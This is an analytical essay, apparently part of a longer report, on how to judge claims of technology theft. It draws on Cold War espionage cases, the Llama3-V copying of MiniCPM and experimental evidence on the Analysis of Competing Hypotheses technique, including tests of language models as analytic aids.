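In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect Western science and technology, with Line X as its operating arm. American intelligence had no proof of the programme until 1981, when President Mitterrand told President Reagan that France had a source inside it. The source, Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell, had supplied 4,000 KGB documents. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), published in a CIA journal, describes the case. Weiss had worked on technology policy in the White House and was one of the few officials who had suspected such a programme.

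The suspicion that the Soviets were stealing American technology rested on small clues. About a third of a 100-person Soviet agricultural delegation to the United States were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Leading figures in the Soviet computer industry got visas to visit a watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before arriving to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor company to the trip.

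When Weiss and his colleagues asked intelligence officials to investigate, the replies included "no evidence", "not usual Soviet practice" and "no sources". The agencies had no instructions to collect information on technology theft, and few if any sources who could report it. If an agency that isn't looking has only a 5% chance of finding a real programme, its reply of "no evidence" should lower the odds that one exists by only about 5% (a likelihood ratio of about 0.95). "Not usual Soviet practice" was wrong. The Soviets had copied the atomic bomb, the B-29 and a Rolls-Royce jet engine, so the base rate favoured copying.

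Vetrov's documents named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and contained more than 100 leads on the people those officers had recruited. Line X had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what Soviet organisations asked for. Weiss concluded that the Soviet military and civilian sectors were largely basing their research on the West's.

The documents are excellent evidence of how much the Soviets collected, but not as good for judging how much they benefited. Weiss himself writes that Soviet computers and microelectronics were more than a decade behind in the early 1970s, and he cites a later Soviet science adviser, Roald Sagdeev, who put the gap at 15 years. These rough figures don't suggest that stolen technology helped the Soviets catch up in computing. It may have helped more in weapons, where the Soviet government put its best engineers. Weiss is not a neutral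 judge, since the documents proved him right after years of dismissals, and he later proposed feeding Line X faulty designs.

The officials who dismissed him could have avoided their mistake by asking how likely they were to find evidence if the programme existed. The answer was "very unlikely", which would have given them a reason to start looking.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

The best-documented AI case involves copying from a Chinese model, which few people in Washington worry about. On 29 May 2024, two Stanford undergraduates and a third developer announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. They claimed that it performed about as well as leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and that anyone could train it for under $500. Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model* reports that these claims made people look more closely. Several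 noticed that Llama3-V resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. Then pzc163, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, listed the code and formatting the models shared and the questions on which they made the same mistakes.

On 2 June ModelBest confirmed that Llama3-V could also read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts, China Daily reported. The MiniCPM team had scanned and labelled the slips by hand and never published the data. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the team, said even the errors were the same (SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*). The students apologised the next day.

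Independent development could explain the models' similar quality, but it was unlikely to produce the same errors in reading texts that only one team had labelled. Distillation could have produced those errors, since anyone could run MiniCPM and train another model on its answers. But the shared code and identical configuration file pointed to direct copying. MiniCPM was free to download, so the students' offence was presenting it as their own work rather than stealing it.

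Anyone could compare the two models without an intelligence agency's help, because both were public. If the students had offered Llama3-V only through a website, outsiders could still have tested it on the bamboo slips, but they couldn't have seen the code.

### How the copying came to light

Analysts didn't uncover any of the three Soviet cases by reasoning from how fast the Soviets were progressing:

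| Copying | How long it stayed hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs's spying | About nine years | American codebreakers read old Soviet messages |
| The B-29 | About two years | The Soviets flew the copy at an air show |
| Line X | About eleven years | A KGB officer volunteered documents |
| Llama3-V | A few days | Users compared it with MiniCPM |

In the Soviet cases, analysts or officials ruled out copying, or failed to consider it, for reasons that had little to do with evidence about it. They thought the rival lacked the materials or the industry to benefit, or they were reassured by a lack of signs of copying when nobody was looking for any. An analyst who wants to avoid this mistake should look hardest at her reasons for not investigating.

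These cases can't show how often analysts miss copying, though, because we know only about the copying that was later exposed. Historians identified a fourth Soviet spy in the American atomic bomb project only in 2019, more than 70 years after the project ended, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). There may be other spies nobody has found, and copied designs that everyone still believes are original.

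An analyst who studied only these cases would also come to trust suspicions of theft too readily, because a list of missed copying leaves out the suspicions that were wrong. Weiss looks perceptive because a KGB officer happened to prove him right. Officials who had equally thin clues about a programme that didn't exist would not appear in the list.

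## Past cases where independent work was put down to theft

American observers have also made the opposite mistake of crediting a rival's own work to stolen or captured knowledge. They did this with the first Soviet satellite, to some extent with China's nuclear warheads, and with the emails of a physicist in Philadelphia.

### Sputnik and the German engineers

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, many Americans explained it by saying that the Soviets had captured the better German rocket engineers. Five days later President Eisenhower told reporters that the Soviets had captured all the German scientists at Peenemünde, where Germany had developed the V-2. But Wernher von Braun, who had led the work there, and more than 100 of his colleagues had gone to the United States.

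The Soviets did have help from German engineers. In October 1946 they ordered the best of those in their missile programme onto trains to the Soviet Union, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* describes the institute near Moscow that received Helmut Gröttrup, who became the group's leader. In autumn 1947 a joint team launched eleven V-2s from the steppe north of the Caspian Sea, and the Germans helped trace a guidance fault that had sent one far off course. The first Soviet ballistic missile, the R-1, was a copy of the V-2.

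After that, the Soviets increasingly worked without them. By mid-1948, most of the institute's Germans were living on Gorodomlya Island, about 200 miles northwest of Moscow, according to RussianSpaceWeb. They designed several long-range rockets there, but the Soviets built none of them. The Soviets then delayed the Germans' return home for about a year and a half so that they would have nothing current to tell Western intelligence. Most went home in June 1952, and Gröttrup and about twenty others followed in November 1953.

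The R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik, was mostly developed after they left. In late 1953 Soviet weapons designers asked for a missile that could carry a warhead of about 5.5 tonnes, almost twice the earlier figure, and the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had to rework his plans. The government approved the R-7 in May 1954. It had about 400 tonnes of thrust at lift-off, compared with 25 for the V-2.

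The historian Asif Siddiqi, in *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), concluded that the Germans mattered mainly in the first years, when the Soviets were learning to build and launch the V-2, and had little influence on later missiles. War on the Rocks gives them more credit, including some for the R-7. The two views are fairly compatible, because a good start with the V-2 may have saved the Soviets a year or two on everything that followed. But German help can't explain why the Soviets got ahead of the United States, which had more of the senior Germans. Since both sides had German engineers, their presence was almost useless as evidence of what caused the Soviet lead.

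American policy explains some of that lead. In September 1956 von Braun's team launched a rocket that could probably have put a small satellite into orbit if the government had allowed a live final stage.

Anyone who compared the date of the Germans' departure with the date of the R-7 would have doubted the popular story. Western intelligence agencies could have made this comparison, because British and American officers had questioned some of the engineers who came back. The agencies generally judged Soviet abilities better than the public did. In March 1957 they estimated that the Soviets could launch a satellite that year.

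### China and the W-88 warhead

China ran a series of nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996, apparently to develop smaller and lighter warheads for mobile missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*, American officials doubted that Chinese scientists could have produced such warheads on their own and suspected theft. In 1995 a Chinese man offered the CIA a large pile of documents. One, stamped "secret", contained design information on the W-88, the most advanced warhead on American submarine missiles.

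A House committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, drew the most far-reaching conclusions. The declassified Cox report, published in May 1999, states that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads and that this had saved it "years of effort and resources". The committee relied mainly on the tests, the document, and an argument that China had carried out too few tests to succeed alone.

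The document is good evidence that China had obtained American secrets. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the man who delivered it, and nobody has convincingly explained why. But if the document contained real secrets, China must have had them, whoever sent it.

The document is much weaker evidence about whether China needed American secrets. A spy service that collects everything it can would probably have such a document either way. Suppose China would have had it 90% of the time if its new warheads depended on American secrets and 60% of the time if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a 20% probability of dependence only to 27%.

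Los Alamos scientists who later re-examined the documents thought the information was fairly basic. According to the encyclopedia article *Cox Report*, they concluded that it was written for manufacturers of reentry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. A weapons designer would have needed much more information.

The committee argued from the number of nuclear tests, comparing China's 45 with about 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France. But countries can learn very different amounts from the same number of tests. The United States carried out 30 tests before its first full hydrogen bomb, while China's was its sixth test, in June 1967. China developed that bomb without foreign help, according to a history in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). A country that comes later knows what is possible and can skip many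 experiments. Britain's case fits the committee's argument better, because Britain also has modern warheads after 45 tests, but had American help from 1958. Since one case supports the argument and the other counts against it, the number of tests is weak evidence.

The committee acknowledged that it didn't know how much information China had acquired or how good China's own designers were, so it could hardly estimate how many years the theft had saved.

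### What the intelligence agencies concluded

The intelligence agencies had released the main findings of their own damage assessment on 21 April, a month before the Cox report, and Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* reproduces them. The agencies accepted that China had obtained secrets by espionage, and they thought these had "probably accelerated" its work by helping it avoid less promising designs. They also listed contacts with foreign scientists, conferences and publications, leaks to the press, declassified American information and China's own work as sources. They wrote that the relative contribution of each "cannot be determined".

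Later that year Stanford University published a critique of the Cox report, edited by Michael May, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, found little public evidence for most of its claims. The three documents differ least on whether China obtained anything and most on what it gained:

| Question | Cox report | Damage assessment | Stanford critique |
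|---|---|---|---|
| What did China obtain? | Classified information on seven warheads | Classified information, including basic design information on several reentry vehicles; full extent unknown | Perhaps some classified information on the W-88; no public evidence for most of the rest |
| Did China use it? | Yes, to build and test new warheads | Probably, to inform its own designs | No evidence traces any Chinese weapon to it |
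| How much did it save? | Years | Probably some time, but its share of the progress is unknown | Impossible to judge |

The Stanford group also found errors that the committee could easily have caught. The Cox report says the United States never deployed a neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation. In fact it had deployed three kinds. The report also says the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen worked on the American Titan missile, but the Titan programme began in 1955, five years after Qian lost his security clearance and the same year the United States deported him.

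Part of the trouble was haste. The House had set up the committee to investigate satellite launches on Chinese rockets. The weapons laboratories became part of the investigation only in October 1998, and the committee finished its classified report in January. Spratt, one of its Democratic members, writes in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the committee took up the W-88 late, in two hearings, and that the record was thin. He and the other eight members had nevertheless approved the report.

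The committee's staff answered the Stanford group in a reply by Nicholas Rostow of Cox's office, listed by the Project on Defense Alternatives, which accused the critics of getting facts wrong themselves. In the committee's defense, the Clinton administration had stopped it from publishing some of its evidence, and Johnston and his colleagues conceded that declassification might have removed the support for some claims. But the intelligence agencies also had access to secret evidence and still couldn't determine how much espionage had contributed. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told reporters there was "no evidence of a wholesale loss of information", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Assail Contents of Report on China Spying*.

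### Later evidence about the Chinese warheads

Both sides in 1999 seem to have underestimated Chinese designers. Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who wrote the Stanford chapter on warheads, thought China's weapons were considerably less advanced than American ones and that the new DF-31 missile was extremely unlikely to carry a new, untested warhead.

Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, writes in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* that China had already tested a warhead called the 535 in 1992. The warhead was intended for the DF-31, weighed 210 kilograms, had a yield of 425 kilotons, and was about 80% as efficient as the W-88.

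The argument has continued despite these figures. *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (Schneider, 2026) relies on Zhang's technical details but suggests that the 535 could be a version of the W-88 adapted to China's needs. Zhang thinks the dates largely refute the Cox report. Chinese scientists had mastered gas boosting, which makes a warhead's fission trigger smaller and more powerful, years before the alleged theft of American data on it.

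Similar performance doesn't favour either explanation much, because anyone who wants a powerful warhead in a narrow cone has to solve the same physical problems. Hu Side, who directed China's weapons laboratory, called its approach "the only logical way" to reduce the diameter, but he would probably have said this even if the design had been stolen. Zhang's dates are better evidence, though some are less decisive than others. He writes that China had settled its approach to the neutron bomb by 1978, but the Cox report dates the first theft of neutron bomb information to the late 1970s, so the theft could have come first.

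Zhang concludes that public information can't show which ideas, if any, China took from American programmes, and that Chinese experts had to do most of the calculations and engineering themselves either way. The intelligence agencies wrote something similar in 1999.

The Cox report therefore overstated how much theft had helped China, though some theft did occur. The committee had decent evidence that China had obtained secrets, but treated that as evidence of how much time the secrets had saved. The September 2026 US advisory on distillation has the same weakness.

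### Wen Ho Lee

If China had secrets about the W-88 warhead, somebody must have leaked them. The Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories, directed the FBI to Los Alamos, and the FBI concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked there. The Attorney General's Review Team, which later examined the investigation for the Justice Department, found that Energy Department staff had made significant misrepresentations to the FBI at the start. The Energy Department's own experts had established only a limited leak, but the FBI received an exaggerated account of their findings and so ignored many other people and places that might have been the source.

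Panofsky pointed out that classified design information was spread across the nuclear weapons complex, the Defense Department and its contractors, so the leak could have come from many other places. If investigators have ten equally likely suspects at one laboratory, and the leak must have come from one of them, each has a 10% chance of being the source. If there is only a 20% chance that the source is on the list, each has a 2% chance. An investigator who forgets the other places will therefore overestimate each suspect's chance of being the source by a factor of five.

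The government dismissed Lee in March 1999 and that December charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secrets, but not with giving anything to China. Investigators had found that he had copied weapons codes from a secure computer system to an unsecured one and onto tapes, a serious breach. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 prosecutors dropped 58 counts, Lee pleaded guilty to the remaining one, and the judge apologised to him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

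A year earlier, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *China spy case*, officials had admitted that Lee had become a target largely because he was Chinese-American and that they had no direct evidence against him. Investigators might have noticed this sooner if they had asked how they would have treated a colleague of his with the same record but a different background.

Investigators might also have looked elsewhere if somebody had read the documents. Government linguists took four years to fully translate the 13,000 pages. Pincus and Loeb (2000), in *China Spy Probe Shifts to Missiles*, reported that the full translation led the agencies to conclude that Chinese spies had collected more missile technology than nuclear secrets. The agencies then redirected the investigation. The real source or sources may have gone unexamined for five years while the FBI pursued the wrong leak.

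### Xi Xiaoxing and the pocket heater

There had been a leak in Lee's case, but there was no theft to explain when FBI agents arrested Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, on 21 May 2015. Prosecutors accused him of giving Chinese colleagues the design of a "pocket heater", an American device for making thin films of superconducting material. He had signed an agreement to keep the design secret. He faced up to 80 years in prison, according to Asia Society's *Falsely Accused*, and the university suspended him.

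The evidence was a set of drawings that Xi had emailed to China. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that independent experts, including an inventor of the pocket heater, swore that the drawings showed a different device. The Justice Department dropped all charges that September.

Paul Chu, a superconductivity researcher at the University of Houston, explained the mistake to APS News (2015). The pocket heater makes films of magnesium diboride, which scientists can produce only without oxygen. Xi's work with his Chinese colleagues concerned materials that contain oxygen, so the pocket heater would have been useless for it. Other experts confirmed that the emails were typical of academic collaboration.

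An investigator who believed that the drawings showed the heater could reasonably have thought the case was strong, because Xi had access to a secret, had promised to keep it and was emailing technical drawings to China. But physicists routinely send drawings to foreign collaborators, so once the drawings turned out to show something else, the emails were about as likely if Xi was innocent as if he had stolen the secret.

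The investigators failed at the first step, which was to identify what had supposedly been taken. David Larbalestier, another physicist, told APS News that prosecutors should check technical details with experts before bringing charges. In an AI case that rests on similar code, an expert should likewise first check whether the code is secret, whether both developers could have got it from the same public library, and whether it does what the accuser thinks it does.

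### The Soviet hydrogen bomb

Historians have not settled whether Soviet scientists developed the modern hydrogen bomb independently. In this design, radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had the idea at Los Alamos in early 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952 with a device called Mike. The Soviets tested a more limited kind of hydrogen bomb in August 1953 and one that used this design in November 1955.

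Klaus Fuchs, who had given the Soviets the design of the atomic bomb, can't have passed on the 1951 idea, because he was already in a British prison. In a 1990 article, "The H-Bomb: Who Really Gave Away the Secret?", Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued that the Soviets could have learned the idea from the fallout of the Mike test. The fallout contained heavy isotopes that form when uranium absorbs many neutrons almost at once. A good physicist could infer from them that the fuel had been under extreme compression.

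German Goncharov, who had worked on the Soviet bomb, published an account in 1996, based on Soviet records, that supports independent discovery. He wrote that Soviet designers were still pursuing other approaches in 1953 and turned to compression by radiation only in early 1954. Andrei Sakharov, another designer, recalled in his memoirs that colleagues collected fresh snow to look for traces of the American test, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

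The delay is evidence against Hirsch and Mathews's theory that Soviet designers learned the idea from the fallout. Suppose a delay of more than a year was 25% likely if they learned it that way and 75% likely if they worked independently. An analyst who gave the theory a 50% chance before considering the delay should then lower that to 25%.

But Goncharov's records also show that in 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets an earlier American design that used radiation to compress part of the fuel. They seem not to have grasped its importance, but somebody may have remembered it six years later. The United States also tested a 15-megaton bomb on 1 March 1954, at about the time Soviet designers changed course. They would have known from news of so large an explosion that a much better design existed, even if they learned nothing about how it worked.

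Goncharov was writing about his own colleagues' achievement, and the records available to him may be incomplete. The case is unresolved, so it doesn't belong in a base rate. Even if Hirsch and Mathews are right, "theft" would be a poor word for it, since the Soviets would have learned the secret from particles that the Americans had scattered around the world.

### What each mistake costs

When a government misses a theft, the thief can continue, as Fuchs and the KGB's Line X did for years.

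False or exaggerated accusations of theft harm people like Lee and Xi, and can damage the accuser's own research. The Stanford group described several effects of the Cox affair. China postponed or cancelled joint arms control work that the United States had proposed between the two countries' laboratories. The accusations threatened to make the American weapons laboratories less attractive to talented scientists. Congress also moved satellite exports under stricter State Department rules, which covered even universities' research satellites. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky complained that the Cox report counted the losses from scientific contact without weighing them against the benefits.

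The affair also had some good results. A presidential advisory panel found that the Energy Department had a dismal record of resisting security measures, and Congress created a new agency to run the weapons laboratories. But the laboratories needed better security whether or not stolen secrets explained China's warheads.

A government that overestimates theft will also underestimate its rival. Americans who thought captured Germans had built Sputnik might have expected the Soviets to fall behind once the Germans left. But the last of the Gröttrup group had gone home almost four years before the launch.

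How these harms compare depends on what the government plans to do with the judgment. If wrongly acting on a suspicion does harm F and wrongly ignoring it does harm M, acting is worthwhile when the probability of theft is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If missing a theft would do nine times as much harm as tightening a laboratory's security unnecessarily, the laboratory should tighten its security when theft is more than 10% likely. If publicly accusing an innocent company would do nine times as much harm as failing to accuse a guilty one, the government should wait until theft is more than 90% likely.

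A 30% estimate of theft would therefore justify better security but not an accusation. The analyst should report 30% whichever decision it informs. If she raises the figure because she fears missing a theft, or lowers it because she remembers the Wen Ho Lee case, the decision-maker may adjust for the same harm a second time.

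## Whether the techniques improve judgment

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but when he published it in 1999 hardly anyone had tested it in an experiment. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found only six experiments and concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgments and may even make them worse, though parts of it might help. For someone judging a suspected AI theft, knowing which parts help is more useful than knowing whether the whole procedure works.

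### Fifty analysts and four tribes

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes the most informative experiment, which involved 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day's training in ACH and then used it on a test problem. The other half used any method they liked and had the training afterwards.

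The problem concerned a captured man from an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts read twelve facts about him, such as whether he wore traditional clothing, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. They then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the right answers are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, if the clues are independent within each tribe. A theft case has the same structure, with hypotheses in place of tribes and base rates in place of population shares.

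The researchers published two papers on the same 50 analysts, so the papers count as one experiment. One covers the analysts' numerical answers, and the other, by Dhami and colleagues, covers their written working. Some rows below include fewer people because the researchers couldn't score everyone's working.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
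| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Picked the right tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Correlation between rated and real usefulness of the clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Listed all twelve clues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked whether other assumptions would change the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Conclusion matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

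The difference in average error is not statistically significant and could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that ACH made the analysts less accurate. It also gives no sign that ACH made them more accurate.

Both groups did badly. Answering 25% for each tribe would have been off by only 13.5 points on average (the errors are 17, 10, 21 and 6), which is less than either group's average error. Numbers picked at random would have been off by 33 points on average.

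One reason is that the analysts' probabilities for the four tribes, two hostile and two friendly, added up to far more than 100%. When the researchers asked only whether the man came from a hostile or a friendly tribe, the two probabilities added up to about 100%. The total was higher when the analysts judged each tribe separately, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. A good list of hypotheses splits theft into stolen weights and stolen methods, but an analyst who does this will probably give the two a higher total probability than they would have given theft as a whole.

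ACH users were much better at telling which clues were useful, presumably because the matrix made them compare each clue with every tribe, but this didn't make them more accurate. Among analysts who worked without ACH, those who judged the clues well also tended to give better probabilities, but among ACH users the two were almost unrelated. The researchers suggest that ACH makes people look carefully at each row but gives them only a crude way to combine the rows. This explanation is speculative, and they would like to see the result replicated, but it fits the R1 example, where the scoring discarded most of what the analyst knew.

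### What happens without the base rates

The most worrying result for a theft case is that only 3 of the 25 people who used ACH, which has no step for base rates, took them into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who chose their own method.

Dividing the correct probability for each tribe by the tribe's size leaves only the effect of the clues, which shows how much leaving out base rates changes the answer. On the clues alone, the smallest tribe would have a probability of about 35% and the correct one about 34%. The clues fit the smallest tribe very well, but so few people belong to it that its probability with base rates is only 8%, and the man probably comes from another tribe.

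Similarly, the hypothesis that theft is the main cause of a rival's progress has a working prior of 5%, but plenty of reported evidence fits it well. An analyst who forgets the prior could easily mistake a remote possibility for a leading explanation.

### Doubtful sources and repeated reports

The tribe problem gave the analysts perfectly accurate information, which real analysts never have. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used a more realistic task. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, who were not intelligence analysts, to decide whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check and two informants, whom the police had graded for reliability on the scale NATO uses.

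Before seeing the cases, the participants gave the probability they attached to phrases such as "likely" and to each grade of informant, so the researchers could calculate what each person's own figures implied. Suppose a participant takes "likely" to mean 75%, and expects a poorly graded informant to be right 55% of the time and an excellent one 95% of the time. According to the background check, the suspect is likely to be a street artist. The poorly graded informant agrees, but the excellent one says he belongs to a gang. The odds that he is a street artist are 3 × (55 ÷ 45) × (5 ÷ 95), or about 0.19 to 1, which is a probability of 16%.

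In cases like this one, participants favored the better-supported answer, but too weakly. Their own figures implied an average probability of 71% for it, but they gave it only about 58%, even after the researchers rescaled their answers to add up to 100%. ACH made no difference to this, or to whether people's probabilities added up. It may have made people slightly less consistent. When the researchers presented the same case again with the roles reversed, ACH users' probabilities shifted by 22 points on average and other people's by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance.

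ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If a participant thought an informant was no more accurate than a coin toss, that informant's claim should have had no effect, but in the matrices it had about a third of the effect of a claim from a perfectly reliable source. The figure is rough because the ratings varied a great deal for other reasons. The same error could occur with company denials and government statements, which look like evidence once they have their own row in the matrix.

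Repeated evidence causes a similar problem. Karvetski and Mandel summarise another experiment, which they ran with Irwin, where some clues were perfectly correlated, so the second added no information. ACH users tended to count both in full, and did so even more when their attention was drawn to the overlap. Analysts could make the same mistake with the overlapping accusations against DeepSeek.

### Whether ACH reduces confirmation bias

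Heuer designed ACH mainly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A team at MITRE, an American research organisation, tested whether it does, using a much messier problem than the tribes one. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), the team gave 24 MITRE employees 60 pieces of evidence about an explosion that killed sailors on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The possible causes were a loading error, static electricity and a device planted by a crew member. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) published the experiment in a journal under the same title.

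The evidence came in four batches. After each batch, the participants said how confident they were in each explanation, and this confidence affected how they rated the next batch. They rarely misread evidence against their favourite explanation as evidence for it, but they gave more weight to evidence that supported it.

ACH greatly reduced this bias in people with no experience of intelligence analysis. The correlation between their earlier confidence and their later ratings of the evidence was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. For experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with, ACH made no significant difference (0.30 with it and 0.18 without). Each group had only five to seven people. The ACH users also rated the evidence as they read it, while the others rated it all at the end, so the timing might explain some of the difference. The experiment also can't show whether less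 biased people got closer to the truth, because investigators never settled what caused the explosion.

Later tests with tighter controls were less encouraging. In 2019, Whitesmith tested ACH with a scenario based on the real intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. According to Karvetski and Mandel, she found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received the evidence. In another test, 191 law students investigated a suspect who seemed guilty. With or without ACH, they mostly chose questions that might clear him, so there was little bias for the technique to remove.

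Trained analysts may need less protection from confirmation bias than Heuer assumed. When researchers gave 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets problems that revealed how they weighed evidence, 66% used the evidence both for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contradicting evidence, the method used in ACH. Nearly all of those who used both kinds changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only three of the nine who relied on contradicting evidence did. Nine people are too few to prove much, but these results don't suggest that ignoring supporting evidence makes analysts more careful.

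Much of this research comes from a small group. David Mandel worked on the tribe experiment, the graffiti cases, the test with repeated clues and the critical review, and he had argued for years that agencies should test their techniques. These sources are not fully independent by the standard that applies to accusations of theft. But the MITRE team and Whitesmith didn't find a reliable benefit either, and nobody has published a large experiment in which ACH made trained analysts more accurate. The closest is an early study that Cheikes and colleagues describe, in which ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not a second.

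### Wider thinking and an audit trail

Defenders of ACH can reply that it is meant to make analysts consider more explanations and leave a record others can check, so accuracy on a puzzle is the wrong test. Heuer recommended it for controversial issues where analysts want an audit trail.

The tribe experiment doesn't show whether ACH helps people think of more explanations, because everyone received the four hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues describe two small studies of junior engineers in which ACH users did not consistently produce more hypotheses than people using other techniques, though neither study had a proper comparison with people using no technique. In the tribe experiment, however, ACH users were more likely to list all the evidence and much more likely to ask whether their answer would survive a change in the assumptions. Both habits are useful in a theft case, where one doubtful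 piece of evidence often decides the result.

The audit trail is less reliable than it looks. Only one of the 25 ACH users scored the evidence by a consistent rule, compared with four of the nine other analysts whose scoring the researchers could check. Only five of the ACH users followed the instruction to count just the evidence against each tribe, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. A manager therefore can't assume that a thorough-looking matrix supports the analyst's conclusion.

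But the researchers could see these mismatches only because the matrices existed. They couldn't check nine of the 25 analysts who chose their own method. An audit trail is therefore worth having if somebody recalculates the result from the matrix and asks about any difference. Otherwise, it may make a weak judgment look rigorous.

The tribe experiment also compared ACH with analysts' own methods, which often went beyond intuition. Sixteen of the 25 analysts in the comparison group drew a matrix without anyone telling them to, and 20 used some kind of scoring. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether writing things down is useful, but it casts doubt on ACH's particular method for combining what analysts have written.

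### Correcting and averaging the probabilities

The researchers in the tribe experiment got much larger improvements by applying simple arithmetic to the analysts' finished estimates. They first made each analyst's four probabilities add up to 100%. Their main method takes the same amount off each figure where possible, so 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error across all 50 analysts by 35%, from 23 points to 15, and removed nearly all of the difference between the two groups.

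Dividing each figure by the total is easier and did slightly better, with an error of 13 points. Suppose an analyst gives theft 20%, distillation 60%, own work 50% and knowledge carried by people 20%, which adds up to 150%. Dividing by 1.5 gives 13%, 40%, 33% and 13%. A minister who read only the sentence about theft would see 20% and have no way of knowing that it was one and a half times the corrected figure.

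The researchers then averaged the corrected answers of different analysts. Averaging all 50 reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below where it started. Most of the benefit came from the first two or three people, and adding a fourth did not significantly change the chance of improvement.

The 61% is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging random numbers also reduces the error in this problem. Random numbers average out to about 25% for each tribe, which happens to be a decent answer. Someone who copied the tribe sizes and ignored all twelve clues would have been off by 9.5 points, only slightly more than the average of 50 analysts' corrected answers. But averaging the analysts' answers also steadily improved their ranking of the tribes, which averaging random numbers can't do. Copying the tribe sizes would have put the wrong tribe first.

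Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. If the British government had averaged its cordite experts' estimates of the V-2's weight, the result would still have been far too high. The people making the estimates should work separately and, if possible, come from different backgrounds. Dhami and colleagues mention an experiment with nine three-person teams, all using a version of ACH, in which confirmation bias was stronger in teams whose members started with similar beliefs.

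American agencies have tried averaging on a larger scale, in a classified prediction market where analysts forecast world events and could see the combined forecast. In one comparison, the market was substantially more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. But the comparison relied on readers guessing what probability each report implied. When the same readers gave their own forecasts after reading the reports, they did marginally better than the market. So the reports' lower accuracy may have come more from their vague wording than from their analysis.

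### Giving the procedure to a language model

An analyst today might well ask an AI model to list the hypotheses or fill in the matrix. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 models suggest explanations from incomplete evidence in *Before the Action*. They took 988 cases from fields such as finance, medicine and accident investigation, removed the experts' conclusions, and asked each model what might be worth investigating. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and its rankings agreed closely with those of human experts.

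Hypotheses from three models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, ranked above those taken from the experts' own documents. This is good evidence that a model can help with the first step of ACH, where people most often leave something out. But giving the models structured techniques, including ACH, had mixed effects, depending on the model. And the experiment measured how useful the suggestions seemed, not whether the right explanation ended up first.

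The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against the standards that American agencies apply to their analysts' reports. The models did best at clear argument and at analysing alternatives. They did poorly at describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions. Those weaknesses matter more than the strengths in a theft case, because the main difficulty is deciding how far to trust a company's logs or a rival's account of itself.

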